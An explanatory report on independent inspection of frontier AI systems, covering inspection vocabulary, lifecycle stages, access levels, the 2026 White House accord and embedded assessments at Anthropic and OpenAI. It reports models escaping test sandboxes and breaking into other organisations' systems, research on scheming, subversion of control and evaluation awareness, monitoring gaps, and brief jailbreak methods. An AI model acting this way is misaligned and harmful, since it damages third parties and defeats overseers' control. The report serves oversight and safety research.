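# Independent inspection of AI systems across their lifecycle: who inspects, when, and with what access

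## What inspecting an AI system means, and at which points it can be done

Independent inspection of an AI system is an examination of the system, or of the company that makes or runs it, by people the company does not control. Inspectors may look for dangerous abilities (such as helping someone break into a computer network), weak safeguards, or gaps between what the company promises and what it does. Banking, aviation, food production and nuclear power have had outside inspectors for decades, often under laws passed after a disaster. Independent inspection of AI is new and mostly voluntary.

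The main subjects here are the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model can produce useful text, code or actions. A system is the model and the software around it, including standing instructions, input and output filters, and tools such as web search. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on broad tests of capability.

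Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) and Charnock, Williams and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, the interface through which other programs send requests to a model, and have not seen the internal systems in which the developer builds and uses it. This leaves most of a model's lifecycle without outside inspection.

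### The vocabulary

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, Bogen (2025) complained that people in the field use the terms auditing, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance interchangeably. Bogen's example of the trouble this causes is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. A red team looking for unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of testers who are free to test as they like. To check one safeguard, a company may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol. A company that orders "red-teaming" without saying which it wants may get the wrong kind of test.

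Older trades have a settled vocabulary, which two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, maintain jointly. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure, and inspection as examining the thing and determining whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that inspection bodies often decide by professional judgement rather than from purely measurable data. For a lift, a testing laboratory pulls a sample of the cable until it snaps and reports the load. An inspector goes to the building, looks at the cable, the brakes and the maintenance log, and judges whether people may ride. A certifier formally states that this make of lift meets the standard. The accreditation company PJLA (2025) lists a separate standard for each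 kind of body: ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17020 for inspection bodies and 17065 for product certifiers.

Most outside work on AI models has resembled laboratory testing. But there is no equivalent laboratory measurement for whether a company monitors its own models closely enough, and Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to apply. For now, much has to rest on judgement. "Inspection" is therefore a suitable general term for any examination of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated requirements or expert judgement. The term also suits work across the lifecycle, because under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the current rulebook for inspection bodies, inspection can cover every stage of an item's life, including its design.

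Inspection includes several narrower activities. Evaluation measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation operating it. For example, the nonprofit METR gives a model a series of software tasks and records which ones it completes. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true. If a developer states how much computing power a training run used, a verifier compares the figure with the machines' records. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside assessment around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to confirm or refute. ISO/IEC limit verification to claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. They use "validation" for claims about future use, where the examiner confirms only that the claim is plausible. Much of what a developer would like the public to believe, such as that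 its safeguards will hold against next year's attackers, is about the future and so falls under validation.

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination that ends in a stated conclusion about claims or standards. METR did something similar when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits of frontier AI, but they place it at the lowest of their four grades of assurance and concede that some other professions would not call such a limited review an audit.

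Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard. A company with an ISO 27001 certificate, for example, can show customers that an outside body has attested to its management of information security. Accreditation is formal recognition that the inspectors themselves are competent and impartial. The organisations that assess companies under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an American scheme, must meet ISO/IEC 17020, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026). Accreditation is not permanent. A new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies accredited under the old edition have three years to pass an assessment against the new one, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*.

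Buck, a member of the AI safety group Redwood Research who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, draws a further distinction that cuts across all these terms, between producing facts and analysing evidence. Testing whether a model can design a cyberattack produces a new fact, while checking whether the argument in a developer's risk report holds is analysis and needs quite different skills. Buck finds it odd that so many papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine the two jobs. He expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts that matter when risks are highest, and the company to produce the rest. If so, an outside inspector will spend much of the time deciding how far to trust what the developer reports.

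### First, second and third parties

Suppose a company called Calder builds a model called Wren. ISO/IEC would call it first-party work when Wren is tested by Calder's own staff or by a consultant acting on Calder's behalf and under its control. A hospital group that tests Wren before buying it is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the maker and has no such interest.

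Sources differ on whether government inspectors are second or third parties. ISO/IEC give regulators as an example of second parties because they represent consumers and the public, while Brundage and colleagues count government institutes among the third parties. People who write about AI mostly follow the looser usage, in which a third party is anyone who is neither the maker nor the customer. If a ministry inspects Wren and also buys it for its civil servants, its findings should be read with its role as a customer in mind.

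Third parties vary in how independent they are. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An employee of Calder can therefore be impartial, and hoping for the next contract may make an outsider partial. The 2026 standard requires every inspection body to be impartial and classifies these bodies by independence as type A or "type non-A". Bogen assesses independence in practice by looking at whether the developer decides which systems the examiners see, what they may ask and what they may publish.

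### The life of one model

Before training Wren, Calder's researchers decide how large the model will be, what it is for and how much computing power to use, and they collect the text, code and images it will learn from. An inspector who came this early could read the plans, the records of where each batch of data came from, and the rules staff used to remove material such as instructions for growing pathogens. Normally nobody outside Calder sees any of this. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, outside evaluators rarely if ever received a developer's training data or even basic documentation of training.

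During training, Calder saves Wren at intervals, and each saved version is a checkpoint. It also keeps logs of the run, records of the computing power used, and the tasks and scoring rules for the later phase in which Wren learns from rewards. With a series of checkpoints, an examiner can work out when a worrying behaviour appeared and what the training was rewarding at the time, which the finished model alone would not show. These materials, too, usually stay with the research staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an exception, in which six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert the company's controls.

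Calder's engineers use Wren to write code and run experiments long before any customer can use it, perhaps with wider permissions than the public product will ever have. Most of what an inspector would want to examine at this stage lies outside the model: the list of files, servers and accounts that Wren can reach, the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) in which it runs, the monitors on its activity, and the records of what staff did when a monitor raised an alarm. Outsiders do not see these by default and may not know that Wren exists. Charnock and colleagues report that during internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

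The next thing to inspect is the release candidate, the version that Calder means to sell, along with the results of Calder's own tests, the written argument that Wren is safe enough, and the record of who approved the launch. Outside testers have done most of their work at this stage. Brundage and colleagues report that early access seldom began more than a few weeks before launch and that testers often had only days for an assessment. The public gets a system card, a document in which the company describes the model's properties and risks.

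After the launch, anyone with an account can question Wren, so its live behaviour is its most visible feature. But customers see only their own exchanges, and only Calder sees everyone's logs, the complaints and the settings. There are also now several versions of Wren, including a small, cheap one, one with extra training for a single customer, and a preview for business partners. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved version and others take the result as a verdict on the whole company.

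Calder keeps changing the product. A new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for passing requests between models can change what Wren does even when its weights stay the same, so a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Calder has records of these changes, but outsiders have to infer them from the answers they get. A small project called stampr-AI takes this approach, checking whether a model's "fingerprint" has shifted. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of inspection to the speed of change, with an in-depth look at management and safety culture once or twice a year, a review after every major training run, release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes from day to day.

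An incident can happen at any of these stages. It leaves logs, an internal report, a list of repairs and, in a careful company, notes on near misses. The company's staff hold these records, and outsiders see only what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose. Even investigators the company invites in may not get full access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but, according to Charnock and colleagues, could neither query the model involved nor directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

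Calder eventually withdraws Wren from sale. The weights remain on Calder's servers, staff may keep using them, and a customer's data centre may hold a copy. An inspector could check who still has access and whether Calder has kept the records that a later inquiry would need. Had Calder published the weights, withdrawal would do little to limit access, because anyone could have copied them.

### Kinds of access

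With black-box access, an examiner can only send inputs to Wren and read the outputs. If Wren will write working attack code on request, this is enough to prove it, but failing to obtain the code proves much less, since a cleverer request might have succeeded. With white-box access, an examiner can study the weights and internal computations for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Brundage and colleagues also recognise a grey-box level, a partial view that may include the probabilities behind each word or the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before answering.

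Access to documents and people is separate from access to the model. An examiner who cannot see the weights may still read incident reports and board minutes, or interview the engineer who built the monitors. Brundage and colleagues' "outside-the-box" category includes documents, source code and training data, as well as permission to train the model further and versions of it without the usual refusals.

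In practice, arrangements mix these kinds. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API, along with the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. The fullest mixture so far is embedded assessment, which Charnock and colleagues define as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically in the developer's offices.

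### Who inspects now

The field is small. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had perhaps a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by models, had a few dozen employees each at most. Transluce examines models' internals, and SecureBio tests for biological risks. Among the commercial firms, Irregular assesses hacking ability, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to break safeguards. The largest government institute they recorded was Britain's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year; its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far less. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members also include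 Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Academic researchers mostly have only the access that any customer has. Most recently, outside inspectors have begun working inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

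### Five positions and four questions

There are five competing positions on how to organise this work. The first, held by many developers, is that they should keep control of inspection and bring in outside testers where they see a use for them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes third-party assessment as a complement to companies' internal teams, "where appropriate". The second, held by Charnock and colleagues and Apollo Research, is to place inspectors inside the developer. The third is for governments to license private inspectors and let a market develop. These inspectors could do the third-party auditing of developers' claims that a group of researchers recommended in 2020. The fourth is that inspection is a public duty, which the state should perform itself or impose by law. The fifth is to open systems to many outside examiners, including academics and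 independent researchers, and to protect those who act in good faith from lawsuits and loss of their accounts.

They disagree on four questions. The first is at which stages of Wren's lifecycle an inspector should look, and how often. The second is how much an inspector must see, and whether Calder can show it without exposing its secrets or its customers. The third is how an inspector can stay independent, which is harder for one with a desk at Calder than for an academic with a public account, though the academic sees far less. The fourth is what would make Calder act on a finding that it would rather ignore.

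## Leaving inspection to developers, with outside tests where they choose

Many developers believe that the company that built a model should run the main safety assessment and decide when outsiders have something to add. The Frontier Model Forum has described how its member companies do this, though it presents this as current practice, not a standard. The American government largely agrees. When six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

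### The case for developer control

Calder's engineers know which safeguards they added to Wren at the last minute and which test results never quite made sense. An outsider who arrives three weeks before the launch will spend much of that time learning what the engineers already know. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies' own safety frameworks as having internal teams assess a model in two stages. They first test whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can contribute at both stages, but they do not replace the internal teams.

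Outsiders' methods are also immature. The same report notes that there are no technical standards for testing dangerous abilities, so assessors design their studies differently and the results are hard to compare. A test may also measure the wrong thing. A set of questions about pathogens may show only that a model knows ordinary microbiology, and a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model hunts for a piece of text hidden in a computer system, may reward puzzle-solving more than real hacking. If the law required either test, companies might have to keep passing it after specialists had stopped trusting it. AI policy can age fast. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.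 But immature methods are a stronger argument against writing particular tests into law than against compulsory inspection, because a legislature can require inspection and let a regulator choose and change the tests.

Another concern is that outside inspection could leak secrets. A thief who copied Wren's weights would have the core of the product and could train away its refusals. Even a detailed description of Wren's safeguards might help an attacker get round them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and having them show that they can protect confidential material before they receive any.

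Developers have a practical reason to concentrate outside tests around release: a model keeps changing during training, so a finding may describe a version that nobody will ever use. The industry body considers open-ended tests most valuable on a version that is in use or about to be. Events in 2026 have weakened a second reason, which is that a model first affects people outside the company at release. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

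### What the outside assessors do

The Frontier Model Forum lists three functions for third parties, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own assessment. Suppose Calder reports that its model Wren falls just short of the threshold for doing AI research on its own. An assessor may repeat those tests with the same prompts and scoring, and may find a coding error or a small change of wording that puts Wren over the threshold. Repeating the tests requires a nearly identical version of the model and exact records of the original tests, which are often hard to get. Assessors can also check the assessment without running tests, by asking whether a test was well designed or whether Calder's conclusion follows from its results. They might notice that Calder has treated a failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. But a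 reviewer who sees only documents can learn how Calder intends its safeguards to work, not how well they withstand attack.

For robustness, assessors use their own methods to examine the model. METR has its own tasks for measuring autonomous research, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not give it. Other testers attack the model by writing jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety training), wearing down its refusals over a long conversation, or asking about a chemical in an unusual notation. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such attacks show safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving its harmful abilities accessible. Agreement between several groups that used different methods is good evidence. However, the methods vary in quality, few people know both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity,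 and testers may miss the most dangerous attacks, which may emerge only after launch, when many more people are trying.

Supplementation means supplying expertise that the developer lacks. A company with few biologists may bring in biosecurity specialists to work out where an amateur weapon-maker would get stuck and design a test around that step. This can greatly improve the company's own assessment, but consultants under its control are first parties, so their work is not independent inspection. A company could truthfully say it had used outside experts even though nobody independent had examined its model. The Frontier Model Forum even allows a company's own staff to do open-ended assessments, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine.

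The developer also chooses the mix of outside tests. A targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while a model close to one might also benefit from robustness tests. But the developer relies on its own tests to judge how close the model is. If Calder's tests underestimate how close Wren is to a threshold, Calder will have less reason to invite the outside testers most likely to notice the error.

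### How a pre-release test runs

A test of Wren would begin with a contract between Calder and the testers setting out what the testers will examine, how they will protect what they see, and what they may publish. Governments make similar agreements. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

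Calder then gives the testers access to the model, usually through an API. It may supply one version with all its safeguards, so that the testers can try to break them, and another with little safety training, because a model that refuses to write attack code will score badly on a hacking test even if it is able to write it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testers may also need the company's rules on what the model may say and a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't find the same ones again.

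The testers can start once a nearly final version of Wren exists, and they have until the launch, on a date that Calder sets. They run their tasks and read the records of failed attempts to see whether Wren lacked the ability or failed because of the set-up. They then try again with better prompts and tools. If Calder changes Wren in the last week, the testers must repeat part of the work or report on a version that customers will not get.

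The American government has asked for more time than the few days testers have often had. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. An earlier draft would have asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted a detailed framework for these reviews in early August. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, Fortune (2026) reported, so the public cannot check which models it covers.

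At the end of the window, the testers send Calder a report. A good report explains its methods and uncertainties and recommends steps the company can take. Calder can correct mistakes, dispute a conclusion, add a safeguard or postpone the launch. It can also launch anyway, because testers under a voluntary agreement have no power to stop it.

Finally, Calder publishes Wren's system card, which may include a paragraph or a few pages on the outside test. Calder writes the card, so it decides how prominently a bad result appears. The testers may publish a fuller account if their contract allows it. A careful reader of either document would look for which version the testers examined, how many days they had, and anything they asked for and did not get.

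### The White House accord of September 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the companies did not specify who would audit the technology or hold them accountable.

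On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The six were chief executives Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to government testing, did not sign.

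The accord, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and sets out four layers of controls. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The company is also to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board is to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure problems are fixed.

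This goes further than a pre-release test in one respect, because the controls cover training as well as deployment. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open turning the commitments into law later.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

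| Commitment in the accord | What the companies agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

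By 6 December none of these deadlines had arrived, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them. The deadline for hiring an auditor is easy to meet, since a company need only sign a contract. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. OpenAI may already have a candidate, because it announced agreements with four outside assessors in November and the accord accepts an "evaluator" in place of an auditor.

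### Who chooses the auditor, and by what standard

The main objection to the accord is that each company can choose its own auditor, decide what the audit covers and set the standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep to the accord even if one's audit was much less rigorous than the other's. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the serious risks.

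The wording is also a problem, because the auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose Calder has a monitor that checks one in every hundred of Wren's actions on its internal network. An auditor could confirm that the monitor does this, and Calder would have kept its promise, even if one in a hundred is far too few. The industry calls this confirmation, and the accord does not clearly require robustness tests. When the White House announced the December dates, it described the auditor's task more broadly, as monitoring "model safety". The companies could adopt that reading but are not obliged to.

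The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman would probably gain customers if developers had to use assessors with minimum qualifications. Such a rule could also shut out some of the small nonprofits that have done much of the technical testing so far. These are reasons to treat Desai's remedies with some caution, but anyone can check the gap in the accord by reading it. Not all the critics sell audits, either. Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University, argued in remarks quoted by Duball that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

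Defenders of the accord reply that it is only a first step. "This is a start," Zuckerberg told reporters, and the regular meetings could produce the missing definitions. The companies did agree on dates within about ten weeks. But the Biden administration also called the 2023 pledges a step towards something more, and three years later the new accord still did not specify who should do the auditing.

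Trump offered a different defence, that the models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to "get into" them. If so, the external auditor the accord calls for will struggle too. Trump also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and there is some evidence for it, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI themselves disclosed the incidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. But Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that its executives had pressed for faster testing. The people who knew the system best worked at OpenAI, but their knowledge was not enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI now faces a class action over it, so a developer that risks no penalty under the accord may still have to answer in court.

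## Placing inspectors inside the developer

Calder's engineers know Wren better than a visiting tester can. Supporters of embedded assessment therefore argue that outsiders should work where the engineers work, with similar access. Charnock and colleagues argued for this in detail in a paper published on 21 September 2026 by GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation. They focus on the risks that arise when a developer uses its own models, because tests through an API largely miss those risks.

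### Five claimed benefits

Inspecting an AI system on the developer's premises can be safer than inspecting it remotely. Remote testers need access keys sent over the internet, which might be stolen from a careless evaluator. On its own premises, the developer controls the rooms and devices, so it can give inspectors more access. Charnock and colleagues regard this deeper access as the main benefit, and much of the rest of their case depends on it.

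They also argue that inspectors need to see the live systems. Calder could build a replica of its internal monitoring for outside testers, but the testers would struggle to confirm that it matched the original, and Calder's engineers keep changing the original.

The third benefit is flexibility. An inspector who notices something odd can ask the person who built it, and can compare the written procedure with what staff do. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they asked how the company had compiled the data it gave them and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Remote evaluators can ask such questions too, but they tend to wait longer for answers when the material is sensitive.

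Embedded inspectors may also find weaknesses before they cause harm. The best evidence comes from METR's pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, which found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). This evidence is direct, but it comes from one evaluator at one company. Inspectors who already have accounts, contracts and some knowledge of the systems could also investigate an incident sooner. That benefit is still a prediction, because METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI only after the break-in.

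### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Other industries have long placed inspectors on site. Charnock and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. These federal employees normally work at the plant, where they watch the control room, walk through the buildings, check safety equipment and follow up on faults the operator has recorded. Section 50.70 of the federal energy regulations requires the operator to give them office space and let them go wherever regular plant employees may go, subject to the usual security and radiation checks. It also forbids the operator to warn staff that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks it to.

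Banks have a similar arrangement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with assets of more than $500 billion. Under section 481 of the banking title of the US Code, examiners may look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They report to the Comptroller. Meat inspection is stricter, because a slaughterhouse may not kill animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

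These precedents show that a hazardous or secretive business can operate with outsiders permanently on site. They are weaker evidence that this will work for AI, because nuclear operators and banks have no right to refuse inspectors, whereas an AI developer invites them under a contract and can negotiate what they see. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish anything.

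### What the contract has to settle

Calder and its inspectors would need to agree on what the inspectors may examine, how they gather information, when they come, how long they stay and on what terms. They would also need rules for publishing findings and for escalating serious ones.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that inspectors cover at least three areas. One is how the developer monitors its internal agents. Inspectors would check whether the monitors cover every important activity and detect harmful behaviour, and whether someone reviews alarms in time to prevent damage. A high coverage figure can be misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

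Inspectors could also test the security controls and permissions that limit what an agent can reach if the monitors fail. They could tell a capable model to try to escape from its sandbox, then record whether it got out and how long the staff took to notice. Charnock and colleagues knew of no assessment that had done this.

Charnock and colleagues would also have inspectors examine alignment, from checkpoints saved during training to the behaviour of models in use. The hardest part is judging whether today's alignment methods will work on more capable models. Inspectors could run their own experiments, and could ask researchers whether they expect a method to keep working for three, six or twelve months and whether a replacement will be ready. The recommended minimum leaves out other subjects, such as protecting model weights from theft, which Charnock and colleagues would add later.

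Charnock and colleagues want inspectors to gather information from systems, people and documents, so that they can check each source against the others. Testing a live system can show how a safeguard behaves in practice, but it may set off false alarms or interrupt someone's work. Staff can explain unwritten habits, but they may also reveal unrelated secrets or become guarded when an inspector joins the meeting. Documents such as incident logs and board minutes let inspectors check the company's reasoning, but lawyers may need time to prepare them.

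They propose that inspectors have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The developer should also grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the inspectors. Under this standard, Calder could withhold unrelated product plans from its inspectors, but it could not withhold an incident log merely because it was embarrassing.

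Inspectors can stay for a fixed period, a flexible period or continuously. A fixed period is easy to plan and staff, but it may end just as the inspectors understand what they are looking at. A flexible period lasts until they have completed an agreed set of tests or reached an agreed level of confidence, perhaps with a maximum length, but the two sides may disagree about when they have done so. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because findings go out of date so quickly. Inspectors who stay can also check whether a repair still works months later. However, a continuous presence requires many people, and inspectors may become less independent as they get to know the developer's staff.

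If a continuous presence is impossible, someone must decide when inspectors come:

- Calder could invite them whenever it sees fit. This is easy to start, but Calder may call them in mainly when it expects good news.
- They could come on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, which gives Calder time to tidy up.
- Agreed events, such as a serious incident or a jump in a model's abilities, could trigger a visit. Many of these events are visible only inside the company, so inspectors would depend on Calder to report them.
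- They could arrive unannounced, as British food hygiene officers do. This gives the truest picture of a normal day, but vetting and equipment are hard to arrange at short notice.

Charnock and colleagues recommend regular visits, with extra ones after important events, as a stopgap until continuous assessment is possible.

Before the inspection begins, the parties should agree on a contract that covers access rights, the handling of secrets, and the inspectors' independence and legal protection. It should also include a procedure for requesting more access. Otherwise, inspectors who find something unexpected would have to negotiate for the evidence with the company it might embarrass.

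### What companies have tried

The March pilot at Anthropic was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the second assessment, a six-day investigation at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI requested the analysis but asked for it to cover only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues, however, give the scope as 26 June to 13 July.

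The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. They had to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had used, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues estimate that this AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

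METR's first publications after this announcement show both the value and the limits of deep access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and a large amount of other unpublished data. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement. The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers could see METR's conclusions but check little of the reasoning behind them.

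OpenAI announced its four agreements a month after Anthropic's. The one with Goodfire differs from the rest in that Goodfire's researchers will examine models during training mainly to help OpenAI's own staff make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in the AI newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. If so, Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to independent inspection.

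| Evaluator and host | People and time | Scope | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Internal monitoring systems, on site |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face break-in | Transcripts and message-board entries; no queries to the model involved |
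| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Risk assessments | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | For the training run, samples of checkpoints, model outputs and monitoring records |
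| Transluce at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and transcripts |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | A team of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal computations |

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI shows how inspectors might use such access. Apollo organises the work around claims that a developer should be able to defend. With a specific claim, inspectors know what evidence to ask for, whereas they could look for danger in general indefinitely. However, they may overlook a danger that no claim mentions.

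The claims concern subversion, in which a model tries to undermine the methods that its developers use to align or control it or its successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the group argues that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence if they are to continue safely:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
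3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Someone would detect reasoning about it.

Suppose Calder makes all four claims about Wren.

An inspector could examine a model's training by testing a series of checkpoints, because a worrying tendency may no longer be visible in the final version, according to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). Charnock and colleagues cite a related change in OpenAI's o3, whose rate of remarking that it was being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A rise and fall would not refute Calder's claim, but the inspector could use it to identify which stretch of training to examine.

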